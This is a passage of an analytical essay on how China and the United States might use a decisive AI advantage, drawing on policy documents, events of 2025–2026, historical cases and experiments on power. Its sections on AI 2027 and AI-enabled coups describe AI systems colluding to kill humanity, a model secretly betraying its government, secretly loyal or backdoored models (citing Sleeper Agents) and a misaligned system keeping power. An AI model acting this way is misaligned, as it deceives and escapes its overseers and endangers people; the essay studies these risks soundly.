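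Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain from the policies it recommends, which include stricter limits on chip sales and action against distillation. That is a reason to check its claims, though independent sources also document the repression in Xinjiang and the sale of surveillance equipment abroad. The paper shows that China represses its own people and sells tools to governments that want to do the same, but it offers much less evidence that China would force such tools on countries that didn't want them. Chinese rules on what AI models may say, for instance, apply to services for the public inside China, not to those offered only abroad.

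Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is trying to win the race to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that, "at any rate in public", China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in the policies that follow from that story.

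Neither the State Council's 2017 AI plan nor its "AI+" plan of August 2025 makes superintelligence a goal. The first aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The second concentrates on using AI in industry, science and public services, and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 90 per cent adoption by 2030. When the US government allowed Nvidia to sell more powerful H200 chips to China, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them, apparently to protect the country's own chip industry. It would probably have accepted the chips if it were desperate to win the AI race within a few years.

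There is some evidence on the other side. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, said the company was working towards artificial superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has long described human-level AI as the goal. Companies' ambitions are not government policy, but the Chinese government could adopt them quickly, and a secret state project would leave few public traces. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if American talk of a race takes hold.

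Even if China is not racing to build superintelligence, that is weak evidence about what it would do after winning. A government may hold back because it doubts that superintelligence is possible, lacks the chips, expects a long contest or fears losing control of the technology. An aggressive government could have any of these reasons. Suppose 80 per cent of governments that would show restraint after winning would not race in China's position, and 70 per cent of aggressive ones would not. If China was initially equally likely to be either type, learning that it is not racing lowers the probability that it is aggressive from 50 to 47 per cent.

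The Soviet Union is a useful precedent. Stalin approved only a small atomic project during the war and made it an urgent priority after Hiroshima. An observer in 1944 could have correctly said that he was not racing for the bomb, but that would not have told them anything about his plans for Poland.

China's current intentions may also be a poor guide to what it would do with a decisive advantage. If China does gain one, it will probably be because it changed its mind and began to race. The leaders who then decided how to use the advantage would have spent years treating AI as a struggle with the United States, and their intentions might differ a good deal from those of today's government, which seems more interested in factories and smart devices. The finding that China is not racing is more useful for deciding whether the United States needs to race, because it suggests that there may still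 be time to negotiate.

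## Evidence on the United States' intentions

The United States has had the world's strongest armed forces for decades and its firms lead in AI, so weakness explains little of its behavior, though it could explain much of China's restraint. How the United States treats countries that cannot resist it is therefore better evidence of how a state would use a decisive strategic advantage than most of what China has done so far. Observers also know more about American decisions, because courts, reporters and Congress make documents public. But the presidency changes hands often, so this evidence goes out of date sooner than evidence about China.

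### Dominance in AI

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, begins by claiming that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In a foreword quoted by Computer Weekly, Donald Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

Most of the foreign policy in the White House's plan, available in full as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), concerns sales and technical standards. In the introduction, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the White House predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain both economically and militarily. The government would export complete packages of American chips, models and applications to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance", to keep allies from becoming dependent on China.

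An executive order of the same day, printed in the Federal Register (2025), adds that American AI technologies, standards and "governance models" should be adopted worldwide. Because the order is about AI exports, "governance models" most naturally means rules for AI rather than forms of government. In March 2026 the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) invited groups of companies to propose export packages, with federal credit and faster licence reviews for those selected.

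Under the plan, countries would buy American AI voluntarily, but allies that undercut American export controls by selling restricted technology to China would be treated more harshly. The plan recommends using tariffs against them, along with a rule that lets Washington regulate foreign goods made with American technology. These measures would pressure allies to obey the United States on one issue. The plan does not propose changing any country's form of government or describe what the United States would do with dominance once it had it.

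Trump has not supplied one either. At the United Nations in September 2026, he promised to encourage the technology and not rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). In a speech at a chip factory in December, he said that "whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins" and that America had a good lead (RealClearPolitics, 2026, *Trump Warns*).

China's AI plans are more modest in tone, but a weaker state has more reason to sound modest. By the same reasoning, if a government openly says it wants dominance, politeness probably isn't what keeps it from announcing a plan to convert the world, and it may not have made such a plan.

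### The 2025 National Security Strategy

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) declares a "predisposition to non-interventionism", which it says should set a high bar for intervention. It promises good relations with other nations without imposing democratic or social changes that differ widely from their traditions, and it criticises earlier presidents for lecturing the Gulf monarchies. It also rejects global domination as an "ill-fated concept" for the United States.

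Those passages describe a state that accepts the status quo in forms of government, but others describe one that wants to change a good deal. Under what the White House calls the "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the United States must be preeminent in the Western Hemisphere and must stop outside competitors from owning strategically vital assets there. The White House also says that the countries that depend most on the United States should award contracts to American companies without competition.

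In the section on Europe, the White House says it wants to cultivate "resistance to Europe's current trajectory within European nations", by which it mainly means migration, regulation and limits on speech. It also welcomes the growing influence of "patriotic European parties". It therefore hopes to change politics in countries such as Germany, although it promises to accept Saudi Arabia as it is. It explains that friends who claim to share American principles should live up to them, and that America needs confident allies. Most Western analysts would treat a Chinese proposal to cultivate resistance inside European democracies as evidence of ideological ambition, and the same standard should apply here.

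It is hard to know how much weight to give the document. Chatham House's *Trump's new national security strategy* (2025) describes such strategies as a mix of public messaging and instructions to officials, and notes that they do not constrain the president. Trump's strategies of 2017 and 2025 read like the work of two different administrations. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), James Acton takes the 2025 strategy more seriously because it was reportedly largely the work of one man, Michael Anton, rather than a compromise between departments. He finds it mostly coherent, especially if one ignores its claims about non-interventionism.

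### Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, about a month after the strategy appeared, American aircraft bombed targets across Venezuela and special forces captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. AFP's *What we know about the US attacks on Venezuela* (2026) dates the first explosions in Caracas to shortly before two in the morning. About 80 people died, mostly Venezuelan and Cuban guards, according to The Week's *Neocolonialism in Caracas*. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called the raid primarily a law enforcement operation, because Maduro faced drug charges in New York. The next day Trump said "we're in charge" and demanded total access to Venezuela's oil.

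Trump let Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, take over instead of the opposition, on the understanding that she would cooperate. She now submits monthly budgets to Washington to receive Venezuela's oil revenue. When a reporter asked in September why he did not insist on an election date, Trump answered, "I just don't think they are ready yet", according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Trump locks in oil deal, Venezuelans ask* (2026). His officials argue that economic recovery will make elections possible, and Rubio said they were arranging talks between Rodríguez's government and an opposition figure.

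The oil arrangements moved faster. In August Trump announced a deal over 65 billion barrels of Venezuelan oil, about a fifth of the country's reserves, which AP's *Trump says US has entered deal with Venezuela* (2026) puts at 303 billion. American oil companies had been reluctant to invest, so the government decided to invest instead. Mint's *Inside Trump’s plan to give the Pentagon a stake in Venezuela’s oil* reports that the Pentagon would take 35 per cent of a private firm with 100-year rights to 17 oil fields, and could buy a fifth of the output at cost.

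*The Secret Terms of Trump's Venezuelan Oil Deal* (Brown, Davis and Rotella, 2026) reviews the 18-page agreement and finds that it gives long-term control to a small group that the Trump administration largely picked. Rodríguez insists that Venezuela keeps ownership of its oil (*Rodriguez assures Venezuela will retain 'sovereignty' in US oil deal*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Trump told an audience in December that the barrels belong to the United States "because we took over Venezuela" (*Trump Says US Is 'Running Venezuela' After Takeover*, Yeni Şafak, 2026).

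Few recent events come so close to showing what a great power does with a country that cannot resist it. The five motives for expansion predict different conduct after the victory:

| Motive | What the United States would be expected to do after capturing Maduro | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Stop drug trafficking, migration and rivals' influence, then leave | Secured cooperation, but stayed involved |
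| Greed for resources | Take a share of the oil | Took a stake in a fifth of the reserves |
| Ideological mission | Hold elections and build new institutions | Had set no election date by September |
| Regime security | Silence Venezuelan critics of the American government | No obvious sign of this |
| Status | Demand public deference | Trump spoke of his "conquest of Venezuela" |

The raid therefore shifts two estimates in opposite directions, a difference that a single estimate of how "aggressive" the United States is would miss. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the United States would impose its political system on others if nobody could stop it. If a state with that aim would leave the old regime in office this long in 30 per cent of such cases, and a state without it in 70 per cent, the probability falls to 0.30. Suppose the observer also starts at 0.5 on whether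 the United States would take other countries' resources. If states that would do so would seek a deal like this one 60 per cent of the time, and other states 10 per cent, the probability rises to 0.86. These likelihoods are only illustrative.

Trump boasted that the war lasted 48 minutes. This suggests that a government with a real but limited interest in a country's oil will act when force is quick and easy. Two days after the raid, Toft (2026) warned in *Can the US ‘run’ Venezuela?* that Washington was trapping itself by declaring its intent to govern. Ruling through Rodríguez has limited the burden so far, but it also means that most Venezuelans still live under officials they did not elect.

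### Other uses of power in 2025 and 2026

Iran has been a much harder opponent. The United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it in 2026, and AP reported at the end of August that the war was six months old with no end in sight. According to Ekonomist's *Trump* (2026), Trump said in December that a naval blockade had stopped Iran's oil exports by sea and that he could finish the country off whenever he liked but was waiting for it to negotiate. He gave Iran's nuclear programme as his reason for the war. That fits a security motive, but a state that wanted to stay free to coerce the region would also want Iran disarmed.

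Trump has also been threatening Cuba. He declared a national emergency over the island in January 2026 and announced tariffs on countries that supplied it with oil. *Donald Trump Just Shocked the World* (Silver, 2026) reports that in November he told a radio host, "I want to get Cuba done before I leave". Neither he nor Rubio has said who would govern Cuba afterwards. Trump says his aim is to free Cuba, but he also described the capture of Maduro as ending a dictatorship.

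Trump has made territorial demands on allies. In January 2025 he refused to rule out military or economic coercion to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and the Panama Canal, and spoke of using "economic force" to absorb Canada. A year later he threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing his plans for Greenland, then withdrew the threat after talks with NATO's secretary general. In December 2026 he claimed that America now had "complete and total control of Greenland" (quoted in Rupar 2026). He uses similar language about Venezuela, where the legal position is more complicated, so the claim is better evidence of what he wants than of who governs Greenland.

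The previous section suggested that China's aims would look much less limited if Beijing began telling weak neighbours which parties could stand for election. Washington has come close to this by telling foreign voters whom to choose. Before Argentina's elections in October 2025, Trump said that the United States would not be generous if President Javier Milei lost. In November he made a similar threat about aid to Honduras while backing a conservative candidate there. He also imposed heavy tariffs on Brazil, partly because its courts were trying his ally Jair Bolsonaro, a former president. The politicians he favoured resembled him politically as well as cooperating with him, which is evidence of some ideological motive.

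The United States' treatment of people already under its control is further evidence of its intentions. Puerto Rico has elected its own governor since 1948 and keeps its own language and culture, but its residents have no voting representative in Congress, which put a board in charge of the island's finances in 2016. Noncitizens have fared worse. In March 2025 the government sent more than 200 Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador, most of them without a criminal trial. They were released to Venezuela four months later in a prisoner exchange. Neither case is comparable to Xinjiang in scale, and neither involved an effort to change what people believe. But the second shows that foreigners may have little protection when American officials act quickly.

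### What advocates of a lead would do with it

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen asks people who want America to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first what the United States would do with its lead. The question assumes that America gets there a year or at most two before China, and that China's leaders then realise their mistake and start racing in earnest.

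Gwern lists several things the United States could do with a decisive advantage in AI. It could hack Chinese AI projects as hard as it dared, or seek a United Nations ban on rival systems and enforce it with air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share the technology to placate China, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth. Advocates of seeking such an advantage rarely say which option they favour. Gwern dismisses the idea of asking the AI for a plan, because it would probably propose an option that people had already refused to carry out. Gwern compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders kept going after it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme. They had no good answer to what would happen when the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

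In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that once it is clear the United States will decisively win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety rules and limits on dangerous AI, and the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. He models the deal on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons and ultimately rested on American military strength.

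Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, so that it can slow down for safety and its rivals can see that they have lost. He thinks a treaty made before then would collapse, because either side could break it and gain a decisive advantage within months. He also admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends.

Aschenbrenner's offer is surprisingly generous to a government he fears. One of his main arguments for racing is that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, with robot police and near-perfect lie detection. Yet a promise of non-interference would leave the Communist Party in charge of China, and the shared technology might help it stay there. He presumably accepts this as the lesser danger. The deal would still involve some interference, since somebody would have to inspect Chinese data centres indefinitely. China would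 also have to trust a promise from a country that, by his account, could destroy its nuclear forces. The section on proving restraint discusses this problem.

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI by securing its supply of chips and denying them to adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that agreed to support its strategy of promoting democracy. The remaining adversaries would become so isolated that they would do better to take the same offer and stop competing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes Amodei's hope that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand.

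Amodei's coalition would seek to change other countries' forms of government, though he does not propose invading any of them. Aschenbrenner's deal would not seek such change. Amodei also suggests that democracies could provide information and AI services that autocracies could not block or monitor. He sees this as giving people access to the truth, but a ruling party that depends on censorship would see it, with some reason, as an attack on its survival.

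*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two more drastic endings. In the "race" ending, American and Chinese AI systems that nobody properly controls agree on a joint successor, which kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, Americans regain control of their AI, but China's leaders do not control theirs, which betrays them in a secret deal with the American system. Around 2030, the Chinese AI sabotages the Party's attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

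Kokotajlo and colleagues offer the slowdown ending as a guess about how humanity might muddle through, and they do not endorse many of the actions in it. In this ending, which goes well for people, the Chinese Communist Party falls and the United States runs the world. That might still worry Chinese officials, even though the scenario is a forecast rather than a recommendation.

The hardest question for these plans is Gwern's last one, about who the "you" carrying them out will be. Aschenbrenner is an investor and Amodei runs a company, so neither will command the armed forces, and the government that does may want something else. Amodei's plan needs a coalition of democracies that promotes democracy, but the White House has disowned the goal of promoting democracy and has threatened several likely members with tariffs.

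### Whether American power would be benign

People who expect the United States to use overwhelming power well usually begin with the checks on its president, who faces elections, courts, a free press and a two-term limit. These checks have sometimes worked even in foreign policy. Bickerton (2026), in *Trump Says Cuba Will ‘Soon’ Be Free*, notes that the Supreme Court struck down the legal authority behind the tariffs on Cuba's oil suppliers. Reporters obtained the terms of the Venezuelan oil agreement, and Americans can publish articles calling it theft, while no Chinese newspaper could publish a similar accusation against Xi Jinping.

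But American institutions mainly protect Americans. After the Supreme Court's decision, the administration found other ways to put pressure on Cuba, imposing new sanctions in May and November on foreigners who did business there. Venezuelans cannot vote in American elections, and Americans who can may welcome cheaper petrol, as Bueno de Mesquita and Downs would expect. Accountability would restrain a president much less from policies that are profitable and hardly noticed than from policies that Americans find repugnant or expensive.

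The second argument is the American record since 1945 of building alliances and institutions that gave weaker countries a voice. Many states chose to join them, and allies have refused American requests without losing their governments. Trump's administration values these arrangements less. In its strategy, it criticises earlier leaders for tying American policy to international institutions, some of which it considers hostile to the country, and in January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations. The best reply is that the alliances still exist and have defenders in both parties. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding a president to leave NATO without its approval. But a president can make an alliance nearly worthless by refusing to honour it, and no law can easily prevent that.

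The case against American power starts from the missionary ideology that Kissinger contrasted with China's outlook. The present government fits that case poorly because it has renounced most of that mission. A contributor to Brookings' discussion of the strategy finds it hard to imagine even a more conventional successor returning to Joe Biden's framing of a contest between democracy and autocracy.

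A president's lack of belief in self-government does not make other countries safer. That belief gave earlier presidents a reason to spread self-government abroad, but also a reason to hand power back. A president without it may leave a country's institutions alone and take its oil. American beliefs about spreading self-government have also changed before, so a later president could take up that mission again and would inherit whatever military advantage the AI race had produced.

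Critics also point to how often the United States intervenes. Defenders can reply that it usually withdraws afterward, and that its targets have tended to be weak and unpopular dictatorships, not stable democracies. Both claims are broadly true of open invasions, but much less so of the secret operations of the Cold War. The United States has usually withdrawn because staying was expensive, and AI could make staying less expensive.

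Finally, critics argue that the constraints at home are getting weaker. Congress did not authorise the attack on Venezuela, and two weeks later the Senate blocked, by a single vote, a resolution requiring Congress's approval for further force there. Supporters of American leadership can fairly say that this is still more opposition than a Chinese leader would face. But critics need only show that a president can attack a country, seize its leader and take a share in its oil without Congress's consent, and that has now happened. The next section covers whether a president could use AI to escape the remaining constraints.

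On balance, US conduct in 2025 and 2026 suggests that a dominant United States under its present leaders would demand obedience and profit from weak countries, favour politicians it liked, and show only occasional interest in democracy. The older record suggests it would do more to promote democracy and show more respect for allies. Predicting how a president would act in 2032, for example, depends on which of these two periods is the exception.

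### How China reads American AI

Chinese leaders distrusted American intentions long before Trump's second term. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". The Party has warned in its documents for decades that Americans want to undermine one-party rule by spreading liberal ideas. Three days after the American AI Action Plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Such speeches are partly propaganda, since China wants other countries to prefer its own offers, but they are consistent with what the Party tells its members in private.

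Xiao found in 2025 that Chinese officials and military researchers treat the capabilities of private American AI firms as capabilities of the American state. A good deal of evidence supports this view, though many Americans would object that Anthropic and OpenAI are independent companies that often quarrel with the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to the National Security Strategy, the government's relationships with private companies help it conduct "offensive cyber operations".

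The government can also override a company. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in 2026, and that users needed the Commerce Department's permission to regain access. During a separate dispute with the company, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5. AI companies therefore don't automatically cooperate with the government, but a Chinese planner would be unwise to assume that the United States would not use an American company's powerful model in a war.

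It is a mistake to treat a firm's statements as the state's intentions. A reader in Beijing who did so would take Amodei's plan to isolate autocracies as American policy, although the White House has promised not to impose democracy on anyone. American analysts made the same mistake when they saw strategy in every missile that Soviet factories produced. Americans also make it when they treat the ambitions of Alibaba or DeepSeek as those of the Communist Party, though this is somewhat more understandable because Chinese firms have less freedom to contradict their government.

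The events in Venezuela probably matter more to China's leaders than any essay. China had lent Venezuela tens of billions of dollars and bought most of its oil, and a Chinese envoy met Maduro in Caracas hours before the raid. A Chinese analyst could take some comfort in concluding that the United States wanted obedience and left the ruling party in office. China's leaders may take less comfort, because Maduro himself was flown to New York to stand trial.

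## Who decides inside the state and how long intentions last

The United States' aims in Venezuela were mostly Donald Trump's. He and a few advisers chose the raid, the oil deal and Delcy Rodríguez without authorisation from Congress. Calling these choices "American intentions" suggests that another president would have made them too, which nobody can check.

An advantage from AI could be controlled by one leader, a ruling group, the armed forces, the company that built the system, or a public that can vote leaders out. They may all want their country to win but disagree about what to do with the victory.

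### One country, several possible decisions

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. It had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union at the time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended air strikes and an invasion, which would have removed Fidel Castro. Two powerful senators, Richard Russell and William Fulbright, also urged President John F. Kennedy to invade. Kennedy instead chose a naval blockade, offered a promise not to invade, and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. A forecast based on the views of the generals, or even of the elected senators, would have been wrong.

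A forecaster can allow for this by estimating how each possible decision-maker would act and how likely each is to have the final say. The numbers here are invented:

| Who decides | Chance of imposing the state's system on others | Chance of having the final say today | Chance if AI lets the leader act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Ruling group | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
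| Public | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Overall forecast of imposition | | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The overall forecast more than doubles, although nobody's preferences have changed. If the leader were cautious and the colleagues aggressive, as in 1962, the same shift would lower the forecast.

Companies make a state's actions harder to forecast because their staff would probably learn what a new system can do before any minister did. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon made an agreement with OpenAI. A government can go ahead without a company that refuses if it has another supplier.

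Outsiders know little about how often the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Chinese Communist Party's top body, restrain Xi Jinping. In October 2025 the Party announced that it had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. Xi evidently doesn't assume the army is loyal, and a ruler in that position has an obvious use for AI soldiers that cannot disobey.

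### How AI could replace the people rulers need

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. Both the paper and Davidson's interview in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) start with how coups work without AI. Nobody can arrest an opposition or occupy a capital alone, so soldiers, police officers and civil servants have to be willing to help.

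Soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the commandos who were supposed to storm the Russian parliament building refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal can also fail, as it did in May 1989, when Major General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him and used other commanders.

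AI could do these people's jobs. Once machines can fight, watch the population and run ministries, a ruler no longer has to persuade people to do this work, and is no longer restrained by the chance that they will refuse. The important question then is whom the machines obey, and Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers.

One possibility is open loyalty, where a head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that follow the head of state's orders, and can defend each replacement as a way to save money. Soldiers in many countries swear to uphold a constitution, but the designers of an AI system may make it obey whoever operates it.

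Someone with access to a model's training could also make it secretly loyal to them while it behaves normally in tests. If that model helps build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, and an army that buys the later systems would get it without knowing. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that part of this is feasible. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. However, a hidden trigger for bad code is much simpler than a lasting loyalty to a person.

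The remaining danger is exclusive access. If one organisation's best model is far ahead of all others, the few people who can use it without supervision could run vast numbers of copies to plan strategy, hack and produce propaganda, while their opponents had only weaker models.

The weakest step is probably the replacement of people who use force. AI already does much of programmers' work, but holding a city would take many reliable robots, and the workers who built and repaired them could strike until machines did those jobs too. However, a ruler does not need to replace everyone, because each person who becomes unnecessary makes the rest easier to watch, bribe or dismiss.

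Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and want military systems to follow the law instead of one person's orders. If that worked, these systems might be a stronger check than soldiers, whose families can be threatened. But a ruler might replace a system that refused, much as the Chinese army replaced Xu.

One reader of the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* objects that the plotters might not end up in charge. They would have to trust AI to take power for them, and could not easily use people to control it. A misaligned system, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, could then keep the power for itself. In that case, even someone who understood the plotters perfectly could not predict what happened next.

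An international race would make a concentration of power more likely. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a system able to overwhelm foreign armies would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. A race also requires speed and secrecy, which leave the public out of decisions. They argue that the case for racing therefore fails on its own terms, because the more decisive the advantage, the less likely the winning country is to remain a democracy. Amadori and colleagues also think it unclear whether the winner's political system would stay stable.

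All this makes forecasts based on a country's institutions less reliable. Courts and elections restrain a leader only while the people who carry out the leader's orders respect court rulings and election results. If American and Chinese leaders could both govern through obedient machines, the difference between the two systems would matter less and the leaders' characters would matter more. In Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's theory, a dictator has to please a few hundred supporters, but a dictator with such machines might not have to please anyone.

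Institutions would still affect who was in office when the machines arrived and who else had access to them. A democracy is also better able to notice the danger beforehand, because legislators and reporters can ask whom a new military system obeys.

### War aims that grow with success

The same leader may want more after winning than before. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United Nations asked its members to repel the attack. In September an American landing at Inchon routed the northern army. Changing North Korea's form of government now looked easy, so American leaders took up that goal and let their forces cross the old border. In October the UN General Assembly backed a united Korea with an elected government. Chinese troops drove the Americans back that winter, which made the goal look hard, and by the summer of 1951 American leaders had dropped it and were ready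 to settle for roughly the old border.

American officials had already discussed advancing into North Korea before Inchon, so the victory there may have let them act on an existing wish rather than given them a new goal.

The pattern is not limited to Korea. The political scientist Josh Rovner finds that victorious states tend to expand their ambitions (American University, *Josh Rovner, Strategy and Grand Strategy in the Aftermath of War*, 2024). Labs wrote a doctoral thesis on the expansion of war aims, *Fighting for more* (1994), and argued in a later article that states expand their aims mainly because they see a chance to gain power over their rivals.

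But winners sometimes hold back. After Prussia defeated Austria at Königgrätz in July 1866, King William wanted to take Austrian territory. His chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, thought Prussia might need Austria's friendship later and worried that France would intervene, so he persuaded the king to take none. A forecast based on the king's wishes would have been wrong. However, Bismarck's restraint was partly due to the threat of French intervention, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage would not face that kind of threat.

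### Experiments on power and behaviour

Historians cannot easily tell whether power changes people or ambitious people acquire power. Experimenters can separate the two by assigning power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* with 478 students at a Swiss business school. The 162 who became leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers.

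Each leader had one follower or three, and three or four ways to split the money. A selfish option gave the leader 50 extra points and took 60 from the followers. The fourth option, which only some leaders had, gave the leader 150 and took 180. The estimated chance that a leader would choose a selfish option rose with both kinds of power:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 0.39 | 0.59 |
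| Three followers | 0.61 | 0.78 |

In a second experiment, participants first voted on what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 per cent endorsed the selfish option, and the experimenters told the leaders so. Leaders who received more power still became more selfish. Leaders who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but power made them more selfish too.

The results may reflect a stronger temptation rather than a change in the leaders' character caused by power. The fourth option tripled the reward for selfishness, and each victim lost less because three followers split the 60-point loss. This distinction matters little for a forecast about states, because a decisive advantage would also give its holder new and more profitable ways to exploit others.

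Other experiments bear on Jervis's idea that fear grows with power. In 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour was about to build a nuclear bomb and had a 10 per cent chance of eventually using it against them. Some read that their country was much stronger and that an attack on the nuclear sites had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding. Others read that the two countries were equally strong and that an attack had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. Those leading the stronger country rated the neighbour as slightly more threatening, although the stated danger was the same. An experiment with 1,434 American adults in 2024 gave a similar result.

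*Hawks Become Us* draws on five surveys in the United States, China and Russia to argue that feeling stronger than another country makes people more hawkish. Another possible explanation is that respondents who could easily attack exaggerated the threat to justify attacking, though the result would be much the same.

Several well-known findings about power have failed to replicate in larger trials. In an experiment published in 2006, people who had recalled a time they held power were worse at recognizing that someone else lacked information they had. The difference was large, at 0.77 standard deviations. When researchers repeated the test with 2,969 people, the difference was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* records the replication as a failure.

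In another famous experiment, with 42 participants, standing in an expansive "power pose" reportedly raised testosterone and risk-taking. The British Psychological Society describes a repeat with 200 participants, who felt more powerful but showed no change in hormones or risk-taking. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a 2023 review, still presents the hormone result as established.

Many experiments also compare powerful people only with powerless ones. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Low power individuals in social power research* that without a neutral group, nobody can tell whether the differences come from having power or from lacking it.

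*Cheating at the Top* finds that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than holding power does. If this is right, the contest for office matters as much as the effect of office on the winner, since dominant people are presumably more likely to compete.

The money games are the most relevant evidence, because the participants had real power over real payments. But they were students deciding about small sums in a single session. A president has advisers, a reputation and years to get used to power, and experiments cannot show whether these make the effect weaker or stronger.

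### How quickly leaders and doctrines change

Intentions also change because leaders die, lose office or reconsider. China has had one ruling party since 1949, which might suggest unusual continuity, but its policies have repeatedly reversed:

| Policy | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Close partnership with the Soviet Union | 1950 | Around 1960 |
| Treating the United States as the main enemy | 1950 | Around 1970 |
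| Collective farming | 1950s | Early 1980s |
| Arming foreign revolutionaries | Around 1950 | Mostly by the 1980s |
| Limiting the president to two terms | 1982 | 2018 |

An observer in 1966 could reasonably have predicted that an unstoppable China would spread revolution everywhere, but twenty years later that prediction would have looked absurd. In 1974 Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations that if China ever became a superpower and bullied others, the world's people should help the Chinese people overthrow it. It is hard to imagine a Chinese leader saying so now. The Party's monopoly on power and its claim to Taiwan have outlasted all these changes, so China's alliances and doctrines seem to change more than the aims most closely tied to the Party's survival.

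Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, tried to stop China from drifting away from Mao's policies. In February 1977 Party newspapers announced that China would uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. By the end of 1978 Deng and his allies had defeated this policy. With Mao dead, the officials who had to carry out his wishes could reinterpret or ignore them.

A government with a 3 per cent chance each year of abandoning an aim has about a 40 per cent chance of still holding it after 30 years and about a 5 per cent chance after 100. Foreigners threatened by the aim can hope to outlast it, but those relying on a promise of restraint face the risk that the government will abandon that too. The next section examines this risk using a formal result on states whose type can change.

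### Goals that machines could preserve

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could end this drift. Lock-in means fixing values or institutions so firmly that they persist for a very long time. They think an institution run by AI could pursue almost any chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not claim that this is likely or desirable.

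Past institutions have failed to preserve their founders' aims for several reasons. People die, and their successors want other things. Written rules become ambiguous in new circumstances. Rebels, foreign enemies and natural disasters can also destroy an institution.

AI could deal with each of these. It doesn't age, and its operators can copy it exactly, so the same system could stay in charge for as long as it had working hardware. When a new question arose, it could consult a preserved AI that understood the founders' goals, or perhaps a digital emulation of a founder's mind, instead of guessing at the meaning of an old text. Copies in many places would let it survive a local disaster. With enough surveillance and force, it could also stop anyone from organising against it.

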